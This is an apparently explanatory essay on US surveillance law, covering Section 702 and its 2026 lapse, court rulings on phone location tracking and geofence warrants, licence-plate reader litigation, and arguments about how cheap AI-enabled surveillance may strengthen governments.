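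Officials argued that they had to move quickly on phone numbers found in captured suspects' belongings, and that waiting for the court to find probable cause for each target took too long. Justice Department lawyers first contended that the President's power as commander-in-chief overrode the 1978 Act. Powell's opinion in *Keith* had left open whether the President could order foreign spying without a warrant, but he wrote it before Congress had passed a law on the subject. The lawyers later added that Congress had implicitly set the Act aside when it authorised force against those behind the attacks. This argument was weak, because the Act already covered wartime and allowed only fifteen days of surveillance without an order after Congress declared war.

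For four years the main resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for a seriously ill Attorney General, refused to certify that the whole programme was legal. Two White House officials went to the Attorney General's hospital bed to get his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway, then changed it when Comey and the FBI director were ready to resign. The public learned of the wiretaps from The New York Times in December 2005.

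Lawsuits against the programme achieved little. A federal judge in Detroit ruled against it in 2006, but an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. An Islamic charity could show this because the Treasury had mistakenly sent the charity's lawyers a classified document. Two of the lawyers won damages under the 1978 Act, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2012, holding that Congress had not allowed people to collect such damages from the United States itself.

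Between 2004 and 2007 the administration brought the parts of the programme under orders from the secret court, which was stricter than officials had hoped. Congress then loosened the law, first with a temporary statute in 2007 and then with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. The 2008 act created Section 702 and protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help to the NSA, much the same protection that telegraph companies had requested in 1945.

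### Clapper and Snowden, 2013 to 2015

Amnesty International and a group of lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 on the day Bush signed it. Their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government might well target, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person because they no longer trusted the phone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue.

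Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the one the plaintiffs feared depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target one of their contacts, and use Section 702 rather than some other power. The secret court would have to approve the procedures, and the interception would have to succeed and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. He added that the money they had spent on travel did not give them standing, because people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that may never come. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the government had the motive and the means to listen to these particular people, and that courts often act on harms less certain than this one.

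A plaintiff needs secret information to pass Alito's test. He denied that this put the law beyond challenge, reasoning that the secret court reviewed the procedures, that a company could contest an order to hand over messages, and that prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used the material. The government's lawyer had assured the justices that defendants would get this notice. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when the evidence was only derived from Section 702 material. They sent the first notice in October 2013.

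Notices are still rare. In 2025, the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain material gathered under the 1978 Act, up from two in 2024. These figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large set of classified documents, which changed what plaintiffs could prove. The first one published was an order of the secret court requiring part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The legal basis was a 2001 provision on business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. With nobody arguing the other side, the government had persuaded the court that every American's call records were relevant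 because the NSA needed the whole collection to find the few links that mattered. *Smith v. Maryland* had already left dialled numbers without Fourth Amendment protection.

The government's privacy oversight board reported in 2014 that it could not find one terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Officials answered that the records also let them quickly rule out domestic links after an attack, a real but modest benefit for a database of everybody's calls. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised the collection. This time the plaintiffs had standing, because they were Verizon customers and could cite the document Snowden leaked.

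A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk programme. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a specific number or account. The law also provided for outside lawyers to argue before the secret court in significant cases. The NSA abandoned the replacement programme within a few years, after it received records it had no right to.

Other documents from Snowden described how the NSA used Section 702 to obtain emails and chats from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Congress made few changes to that programme, and later challenges to it failed. In 2017 Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, established standing to challenge another part of the collection, because its traffic was so large and spread out that the NSA had almost certainly collected some of it. An appeals court ended the case in 2021 to protect state secrets.

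### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, the secret court reviews an annual certification from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead of approving individual targets. The certification describes the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and includes the agencies' rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the messages. The judge decides whether the certification and rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and considers how well the agencies followed earlier versions of the rules.

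Judges sometimes reject certifications. In February 2025 the court rejected a new one on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard that applies to information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. The other certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism and weapons proliferation.

Analysts then pick the targets. For each phone number or email address, they must explain in writing why they believe the user is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence. A foreign official or businessman could qualify without being a spy or a suspect. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards. The NSA or the FBI can direct an American provider to hand over the messages, but the provider can't supply content it is unable to decrypt.

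| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Targets of individual court orders based on probable cause | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| FBI queries about US persons (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about US persons approved or used by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

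ODNI stresses that someone decides on each target individually, so this is not bulk collection. That is a fair distinction from the old phone records programme, but the current system is much looser than the 1978 one, judging by the first two rows of the table.

The NSA also collects Americans' messages when they write to its foreign targets. If a target in Lagos emails a cousin in Ohio, the NSA gets the cousin's replies. Lawyers call this incidental collection, and the agencies expect it. They may not, however, target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it holds. The best outside evidence is from 2014, when The Washington Post examined about 160,000 intercepted conversations that Snowden had supplied. Nine in ten of the account holders were not the intended targets, and nearly half of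 the files contained details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans.

Agencies store these messages, and their rules normally require them to hide an American's name in reports to other agencies unless the recipient needs it. But staff can search the stored messages for a particular American, known as a US-person query, without a warrant. They must have a specific factual basis for expecting to find foreign intelligence, and must design the search to avoid returning much else.

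The FBI receives, and can search, only data on targets relevant to its open national security investigations, about 3 percent of the total in 2025. Even so, its queries have caused most of the controversy, because the Bureau also investigates Americans for ordinary crimes.

### What the secret court found

The court's opinions, which the government released in redacted form, are the main evidence of abuse. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, because its cable-tapping equipment could not separate them from bundles that also contained a target's messages. He held that the agency's handling of this material violated the Fourth Amendment, and complained that the government had misdescribed a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years.

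Later opinions concentrated on the FBI. In March 2017 the Bureau searched for more than 70,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems, although its own lawyers had advised against going ahead without further approval. An opinion from 2022 described compliance problems as "persistent and widespread", and gave examples:

- An analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, of whom only eight had sufficient ties to foreign influence.
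- Staff searched for 133 people whom police had arrested around the racial justice protests of 2020.
- After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, an analyst ran about 23,000 queries without any sign of foreign involvement.

Another opinion described a query about a state judge who had complained to the Bureau about a police chief. Improper queries involved people on both the left and the right, which partly explains why each party is divided over the warrant question.

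The FBI blamed misunderstanding of the rules and software that searched the Section 702 data by default. That is plausible for most of the errors, but less so for the one involving the judge. The FBI changed the software and tightened approvals in 2021 and 2022, and government reviewers later found that about 98 percent of its queries complied with the rules. The number of queries also fell steeply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the FBI's figure of 119,383 for 2022, compared with 5,518 for 2024.

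In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote many of the FBI's changes into law. FBI staff must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, write down a justification, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before a US-person query. The Justice Department must audit every such query within 180 days. The Bureau can no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet its duties in litigation or to deal with a threat to someone's life or safety. An amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

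The same law widened the definition of companies that must help with surveillance to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

These counts measure search terms, not people. One American may account for ten terms, and the FBI counts a repeated search once. If the FBI runs fifty queries as a batch and one concerns an American, it counts all fifty. ODNI attributes the low totals since 2024 largely to the new controls and to caution among staff. The number of terms used by the other agencies roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024.

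### Should a search need a warrant?

Officials who oppose a warrant requirement argue that a query collects nothing new, because the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that it helps staff find the ones that matter. A query may also clear someone, such as a woman who shares a name with a terrorist. Some queries look for victims. ODNI estimates that the FBI used 786 terms in 2025 mainly to protect the person it was searching for. At an early stage, investigators often can't show probable cause about a person who may be a victim, a suspect or neither.

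There is also the practical objection that requiring a warrant for each person would probably multiply the secret court's work, even allowing for several search terms per person. In 2025 the court issued 278 individual orders based on probable cause, while the agencies used more than 15,000 search terms about US persons.

Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that without Section 702 data, the FBI would have to persuade a judge before reading an American's email in the United States. They see no reason to drop that rule because the American happened to write to a foreigner whom the NSA was watching. The 2024 reforms leave approval inside the Bureau, much as the Justice Department wanted in *Keith*. Warrant bills can answer part of the practical objection by exempting emergencies and people who consent, or by requiring a warrant only before staff read the content that a query finds.

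The courts have begun to agree with the critics on the law. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who tried to join a terrorist group in Pakistan, learned after pleading guilty that the government had used Section 702 material. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the incidental collection, but treated later queries as separate events that must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. In a ruling released in January 2025, which does not bind other courts, the trial judge held that the queries in his case had required a warrant, but she let the evidence stand because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

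Supporters of renewal also stress that the government depends heavily on the programme. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing the programme "would increase risk to the Joint Force", in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). Outsiders can't check the 60 percent figure. Even if it is right, it is a reason to keep collecting from foreigners, which a warrant rule for searches about Americans would still allow.

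Both sides can cite the fall in FBI queries. It suggests that internal controls can work, and also that the Bureau could do without many of the searches it used to run.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after several short extensions and a failed House vote the day before. Democratic support had collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and federal mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

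Collection continued because existing orders and directives last until their own expiry dates under the 2008 law's transition rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The secret court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that favours a warrant rule, calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027.

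Companies would have a poor case for refusing to cooperate now, though some commentators thought they might refuse. The transition rules preserve the companies' duty to comply and their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold a company in contempt. In a similar case in 2008, after the temporary 2007 statute had expired, the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under that statute.

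If the certification runs out without a new law, the government will generally need an individual order, with probable cause, for each target whose messages it wants to collect this way. It could not plausibly get orders for 350,000 people. The lapse also ended some protection for Americans, because Congress had set the same expiry date for Sections 703 and 704, which required a court order before the government targeted an American overseas.

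Shortly before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An order covering wiretaps inside the United States would revive the 2001 dispute over whether a President can override the 1978 Act.

Republicans and some senior Democrats want to renew Section 702 before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew it this year because he expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought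 a warrant rule for years, opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge he had never felt so close to getting them.

Himes is candid about his reasoning, which is also his opponents' best argument for waiting. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the inclusion of Section 702 in the defence bill, which would spare members a separate vote on the warrant question. The groups also want to stop agencies buying Americans' data from brokers. On 18 November House and Senate negotiators had not yet decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill, and an account published on 4 December reported no decision.

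### What a language model would change

In 2011 Judge Bates wrote that the NSA collected more than 250 million internet messages a year under Section 702. Reading them all at one a minute would have taken about 2,000 analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year. Most of the messages therefore went unread unless someone searched for them, and the rules developed on that assumption. The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" messages. A person picks a name or an email address, and the system records the term.

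A language model can read every stored message on a subject, so an analyst could ask one to list the people who seem to be evading sanctions. The request names nobody, so officials might argue that it is not a US-person query, even if the answer names several hundred Americans. In that case, the requirements for a written justification, a supervisor's approval and an audit might not apply, and the published count of US-person queries would stay low while far more Americans came under scrutiny.

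In 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff had been using a filter to pull up messages between surveillance targets and particular people, including Americans, without treating this as a query. The case shows how a new way of finding messages, even one that doesn't use a language model, can fall outside rules that Congress wrote for the old one.

A model could still read only what the agencies had collected from targets' communications, and the FBI could use it only on the Bureau's own small share. Any search would have to be likely to produce foreign intelligence, and the secret court could examine the practice at its next yearly review if the government told it. FBI staff already need a lawyer's approval for any batch search, whatever its size, and Congress or the court could impose a similar rule on automated reading.

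The public record does not establish that any agency has run a language model over all the communications collected under Section 702. The documented uses of automation are older and narrower. The NSA was sorting telegrams by computer in the 1960s, and Snowden's documents described software that turned phone calls into searchable text. Fear of broader use rests on what language models can now do and on the agencies' obvious interest in using them.

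The same tools could also help the people who oversee the agencies. Software could check every query against its written justification, so that lawyers don't have to do it months later. Officials have resisted estimating how many Americans' messages they hold, partly because analysts would have to read private messages to find out whose they were. A model could make a rough count without anyone reading the messages.

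## Location tracking and license-plate cameras in court, 2012 to 2026

Police can learn a lot about people from where they go, without reading anything they write. Seeing a car outside a hospital one afternoon tells them very little. If the same car is there every weekday for two months, then outside a funeral home, then outside a lawyer's office, a stranger can guess that someone close to the driver has died and that the driver is settling the estate. The driver made all these trips in public, but only someone who had followed the car for months could have connected them.

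For a long time, the Fourth Amendment did not clearly protect people from location tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. It seems to follow that if one sighting is not a search, a thousand are not either. The opposing view, known as the mosaic theory, holds that a collection of observations can invade privacy even when no single one does.

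In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how few observations it takes to single someone out. They had fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, without names, which showed roughly where each phone was and in which hour. They picked a few of a person's points at random and checked whether anyone else's record also contained them. Four points singled out 95 percent of people, and two singled out more than half. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would make people only about a fifth less unique.

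Someone who has singled out a location record can put a name to it only if they also know, from a home address or a dated photograph, that a particular person was at those places. Police can often find that out, so removing names from location records protects people much less than it seems to.

### Jones and Carpenter

Federal agents suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. After their warrant had expired, they attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep he drove and recorded its movements for 28 days. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on trespass, because the agents had physically placed a device on his vehicle. That reasoning did not cover records that a company already held.

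Five justices thought the long tracking itself invaded Jones's privacy. One of them, Sonia Sotomayor, also joined the trespass opinion. Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, reasoned that following a car for weeks had been so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could fairly assume that nobody was secretly recording every trip. He thought four weeks was clearly too long but did not specify a limit.

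*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied this reasoning to phone companies' records. Investigators of robberies at Radio Shack and other stores had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone-tower records with a court order that required less than probable cause. One company supplied 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search, and left open whether obtaining fewer days of records would be.

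Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned partly that phones reveal more than a GPS tracker on a car, because people carry them into homes and doctors' offices. He also pointed out that phone companies keep records on everyone, so the police can look up a person's past movements without having decided in advance whom to follow. The third-party doctrine did not apply, because a phone creates the records automatically and people can hardly do without one. Alito dissented, although Roberts had quoted his opinion in *Jones*. Alito argued that ordering a company to produce its own records was not a search of the customer.

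### The geofence case

In May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and video showed that he had come from beside a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police got no further. In June they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes a search in three steps:

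1. Google listed, without names, every phone in its records that had been within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19.
2. Officers picked nine of these, and Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., inside the circle or anywhere else.
3. Officers picked three of the nine, and Google gave their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area just after it. He pleaded guilty and appealed the use of the evidence.

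Geofence warrants suit crimes like this one, where police know the place and time but have no suspect. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. How often they work is somewhat uncertain.

The data in Chatrie's case came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position every two minutes or so, or about 720 times a day, compared with 101 location points a day in Carpenter's case. It placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, whereas cell towers had placed Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. It could also estimate which floor of a building a phone was on.

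On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. The government had mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little for obtaining them to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be intensely private, and that police can use such data to see who attended a political rally. She added that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much the police obtain. In *Katz*, agents had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

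The government conceded that two hours of tracking someone into a home would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers can't know beforehand what their tracking will show, so its legality can't depend on the result. She also distinguished *Knotts*, where the police used a crude beeper to follow a car only on public roads.

Kagan's broadest argument changes the mosaic theory. The objection in *Jones* was to how much the agents had collected, but Kagan objected to how much the police *could* collect, because an officer who picks two hours out of a complete record has access to all of it. Under this approach, judges do not have to decide whether six hours is too many. But Justice Neil Gorsuch reasonably asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for two hours should be a search when an officer could have tailed him for as long without a warrant. The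 best answer in her written opinion is that an officer has to choose whom to tail, and cannot tail everyone near a bank or go back later and tail someone in the past.

The government also argued under the third-party doctrine that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements with Google. It said people could live without Location History, since only about a third of account holders used it. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, often warning that a device would not "work correctly" without it, and that the prompt did not explain how often Google would record their location. She reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, and if that cancelled their rights, *Carpenter* would protect only people who carried a phone without using it.

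Gorsuch agreed with the result but wanted to abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. Because Chatrie could edit, export and delete his Location History, Gorsuch treated it as Chatrie's property, left with Google much as a diner leaves car keys with a valet.

### What the dissenters argued, and what went back

Alito thought the Court should not have decided the case. Most of the appeals judges had found that the police relied on their warrant in good faith, which normally lets prosecutors use the evidence even if the warrant was defective. Google had also moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. Justice Clarence Thomas joined this part of the dissent.

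Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court was right to take the case but agreed with Alito that there had been no search. They compared Chatrie with the bank customer in *Miller*, who gave a company information in return for a service. They thought the case had little in common with *Carpenter*, because the location data covered two hours instead of 127 days, centred on a public business and came from a service that most people never turned on.

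Writing only for himself, Alito also asked why a phone's location deserves protection when bank records do not. Card payments can show which psychiatrist someone sees and which church they support. He asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Kagan's opinion doesn't settle these questions. She wrote that people don't give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do", which would seem to cover those purchases, searches and payments, but her holding concerns only location.

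The Court left two questions to the appeals court, which must decide whether the warrant was valid at each step and may reconsider whether the evidence is admissible because the officers acted in good faith. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" and gave no criteria. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 people, and reduced the number only because Google insisted, though it had no duty to limit them. Three of the nine people they settled on had made trips that included homes, a school and a hospital.

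*Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), published by the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law, predicts that the good-faith exception will apply, in which case Chatrie would gain nothing from winning. The ruling matters more for other companies that collect location data, because police who demand that data will now normally need a warrant. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep customers' locations. The Court did not rule on agencies buying the data instead.

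A warrant may not be much of an obstacle to police. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) quotes Jason Hong, a computer scientist, who calls it "a pretty low bar" because judges approve most applications. But some judges may refuse. In February 2025, a magistrate judge in Mississippi turned down the FBI's request for four "tower dumps", in which a phone company lists every device that connected to a tower during a set period. The FBI wanted them to investigate violent crimes around Jackson. After *Chatrie*, Judge Carlton Reeves held that such searches are unconstitutional in themselves, according to Court Watch. That ruling goes well beyond anything the Supreme Court has decided, and if higher courts agree with it, no warrant could authorise a tower dump.

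### How plate readers work, and how police use them

A license-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. Officers can look up where a car has been or ask for an alert when a car on a list goes by. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, normally keeps the records for 30 days. Police departments can share their records with one another, so an officer may be able to search records from other states.

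AI lets police search for a car without knowing its plate number. The camera software also records a car's make, model and colour, and often dents, roof racks and bumper stickers, according to Ludwig (2026), which cites DeFlock.org, a site critical of the cameras. This helps police because witnesses tend to remember a colour or a dent better than a number. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, a witness described a suspicious car. Flock cameras in Providence, Rhode Island, had recorded it earlier, and that led police to the car's rental records.

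Police can also search for stickers to find people by their opinions. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago. A camera near her home reads the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper and alerts federal agents. The example is not evidence that agents do this, but if the software indexes stickers, as Ludwig reports, only policy or law would stop an agency from setting up such an alert.

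The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed ten months of Flock searches and found that police agencies across the country had run searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 such searches in 2025. Some may have concerned a crime committed at a protest, so the figure alone doesn't show how many were improper.

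A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock cameras to track a former girlfriend. In May 2025, authorities in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. Sheriff Adam King said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital (quoted in Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). 404 Media, which broke the story, later reported that court records showed deputies had also opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her.

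### Are plate searches "searches"?

Most judges have said no. In *Chatrie* the Court did not mention plate readers, so both sides now argue from what it wrote about phones. Four rulings from 2026, the first of them before *Chatrie*, mark out the dispute:

| Place | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk, Virginia (January) | Residents challenged a network of 176 cameras | No violation |
| Tulsa County, Oklahoma (October) | A deputy looked up a month of one driver's movements | Unconstitutional search, evidence suppressed |
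| San Jose, California (October) | Two non-profits challenged warrantless searches of data from nearly 500 cameras | Dismissed, appeal planned |
| Alabama (November) | A defendant asked the court to suppress plate-reader evidence | Refused |

In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis wrote that federal and state courts had "almost uniformly" found that photographing plates on public roads, or querying a database of the photographs, is not a search. He held that Norfolk's network was not extensive enough to be unconstitutional, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. He had a precedent for considering extent. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia ruled against Baltimore's use of planes that filmed most of the city for hours a day, even though the film showed people only as dots moving outdoors.

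The Oklahoma case began when Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy parked beside a highway, saw a Mazda with California plates. According to *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance* (Constantin, 2026), he followed the car only because of its plates and looked it up in Flock. The search returned more than 50 sightings over a month, which showed a short trip from Oklahoma to the California-Arizona border and back. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely. After giving her a warning, he told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Prosecutors charged her with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute it.

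On 1 October Judge Sara Hill suppressed all evidence that officers gathered after the Flock search began. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" because it collects information about every passing vehicle and supplies it on demand. Smalley (2026) explains in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* that she relied repeatedly on *Chatrie* but did not hold that every plate search needs a warrant. Three other federal courts in Oklahoma had ruled the other way.

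In late November Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. The defendant was accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, and that a camera gives only "a snapshot" of a car at one moment. Hill had warned that plate readers could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city", but Lewis replied that he had to judge the system as it was. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) similarly argues that separate still images at fixed places are fundamentally different from a continuous log.

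*Chatrie* supports Lewis on public roads. Kagan described the limit to public roads as crucial to *Knotts*, and she was alarmed by the government's ability to follow a phone through both public and private places. A plate reader can't follow anyone indoors. But the limit doesn't settle the question by itself, because Jones's Jeep was on public roads too, and in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* the Court approved the view of the five justices who thought that tracking it for weeks invaded his privacy.

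The snapshot argument is harder to assess. Cameras recorded Kyle's car less than twice a day on average, so a month of plate data is far less detailed than a phone's record. But two hours of Location History contains only about sixty points, and the deputy had about fifty on Kyle. Those fifty showed a trip across several states, which probably reveals more about a person than sixty points around a bank. Lewis's refusal to consider the future also fits poorly with *Carpenter*, where Roberts wrote that the Court had to take account of more sophisticated systems "already in use or in development".

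Hill's ruling also has a weakness, because she needed to show that drivers have a protected interest in the record of where they drive, and *Chatrie* only partly supports that. Kagan rejected the idea that an intrusion counts only once it "goes too far", but she was writing about phone records, which *Carpenter* had already protected. Whether plate records deserve protection may still depend on how complete they are. The facts of the case support Hill's conclusion better than most would, since the deputy had no reason to suspect Kyle and looked at a whole month of records.

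Judges might compromise by requiring police to get a warrant to see a car's history but not to check which cars passed a robbery. That would keep the most useful searches easy. However, a list of every car near a crime scene is much the same as a geofence, which the Court treated as a search in *Chatrie*. Judges who want this compromise will have to distinguish tracking cars on roads from tracking phones.

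The judge dismissed the San Jose case on a demurrer, which asks whether plaintiffs would have a case even if their factual claims were true, before the parties could argue over evidence about coverage. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026) argue that the judge ignored the Supreme Court's concern with data that builds up over time. They write for EFF, which represents the plaintiffs with the ACLU of Northern California. Norfolk's plaintiffs got past the dismissal stage. Both cities have around three cameras per square mile, so evidence about how much San Jose's cameras capture might not have changed the result. Still, if coverage matters as much as Davis thought, a court needs that evidence before it can decide.

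Flock expects an appeals court to overturn Hill's decision. Hill also found that Alaniz had held Kyle for an unlawfully long time after the warning, so a higher court might uphold the suppression on that ground without ruling on plate readers. Until appeals courts rule on plate searches, drivers who sue an officer for damages over one will probably face a qualified immunity defense. Some cities and states have already cancelled contracts or limited the cameras by statute.

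## Does cheap surveillance entrench rulers? Argument and evidence, 2014 to 2026

Justice Alito wrote in *Jones* that following a car for weeks had been too expensive for police to do often, but he gave no figures. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston, a lawyer, and Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, estimated what federal agents would spend to track one person around the clock for 28 days, as they had tracked Jones.

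| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, with two agents following it | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

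Following a car covertly for four weeks cost the FBI about 770 times as much as tracking it by GPS. An agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Agents need about five cars to avoid alerting the driver, so that one can take over whichever way the suspect turns. Five agents cost $250 an hour and their cars another $25, which comes to $184,800 over the 672 hours in four weeks. A GPS tracker takes one agent an hour to fit and an hour to remove while a second agent keeps watch, so their time costs $200, and the subscription costs $40. For a single day the ratio is only about 28, because fitting and removing the tracker costs the same however long it stays on the car. Soltani (2014) gave this one-day figure in his own summary in *The Cost of Surveillance*.

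Plate readers cost even less per person tracked, because police don't have to choose a suspect first. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in Flock, says in *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities* that the company's first customers, homeowners' associations, paid $2,000 to $3,000 a year per camera. At that price, Norfolk's 176 cameras would cost $352,000 to $528,000 a year, roughly the pay of three or four FBI agents.

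Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of analyzing what agents collect. Officers used to have to do the analysis themselves, and AI is now reducing that cost too. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes mass surveillance, which computers and networks made possible, from mass spying, which AI makes possible. He notes that AI systems can now answer plain-language questions about video footage.

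Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to find that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. This test fits the Supreme Court's decisions fairly well. The beeper that the Court allowed in *Knotts* cost a bit under half as much as following a suspect with five cars, whereas a GPS tracker cost about a three-hundredth as much as a beeper. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary, and the Court has never adopted it. They answer the objection that efficient policing is not unconstitutional by saying that they welcome ordinary improvements, but that a sudden, very large increase in police power needs new legal limits.

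### The argument in four steps

Other writers have extended this reasoning from the privacy of suspects to the power of governments. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A government that wants to suppress opposition needs many people to cooperate, including officers, informers, analysts and guards.
2. These people limit what rulers can do, because they cost money and because they can refuse, resign, leak or change sides.
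3. AI can do much of their work for far less money, and it will not refuse unless its makers have designed it to refuse illegal orders.
4. The limit therefore weakens, unless the law supplies another.

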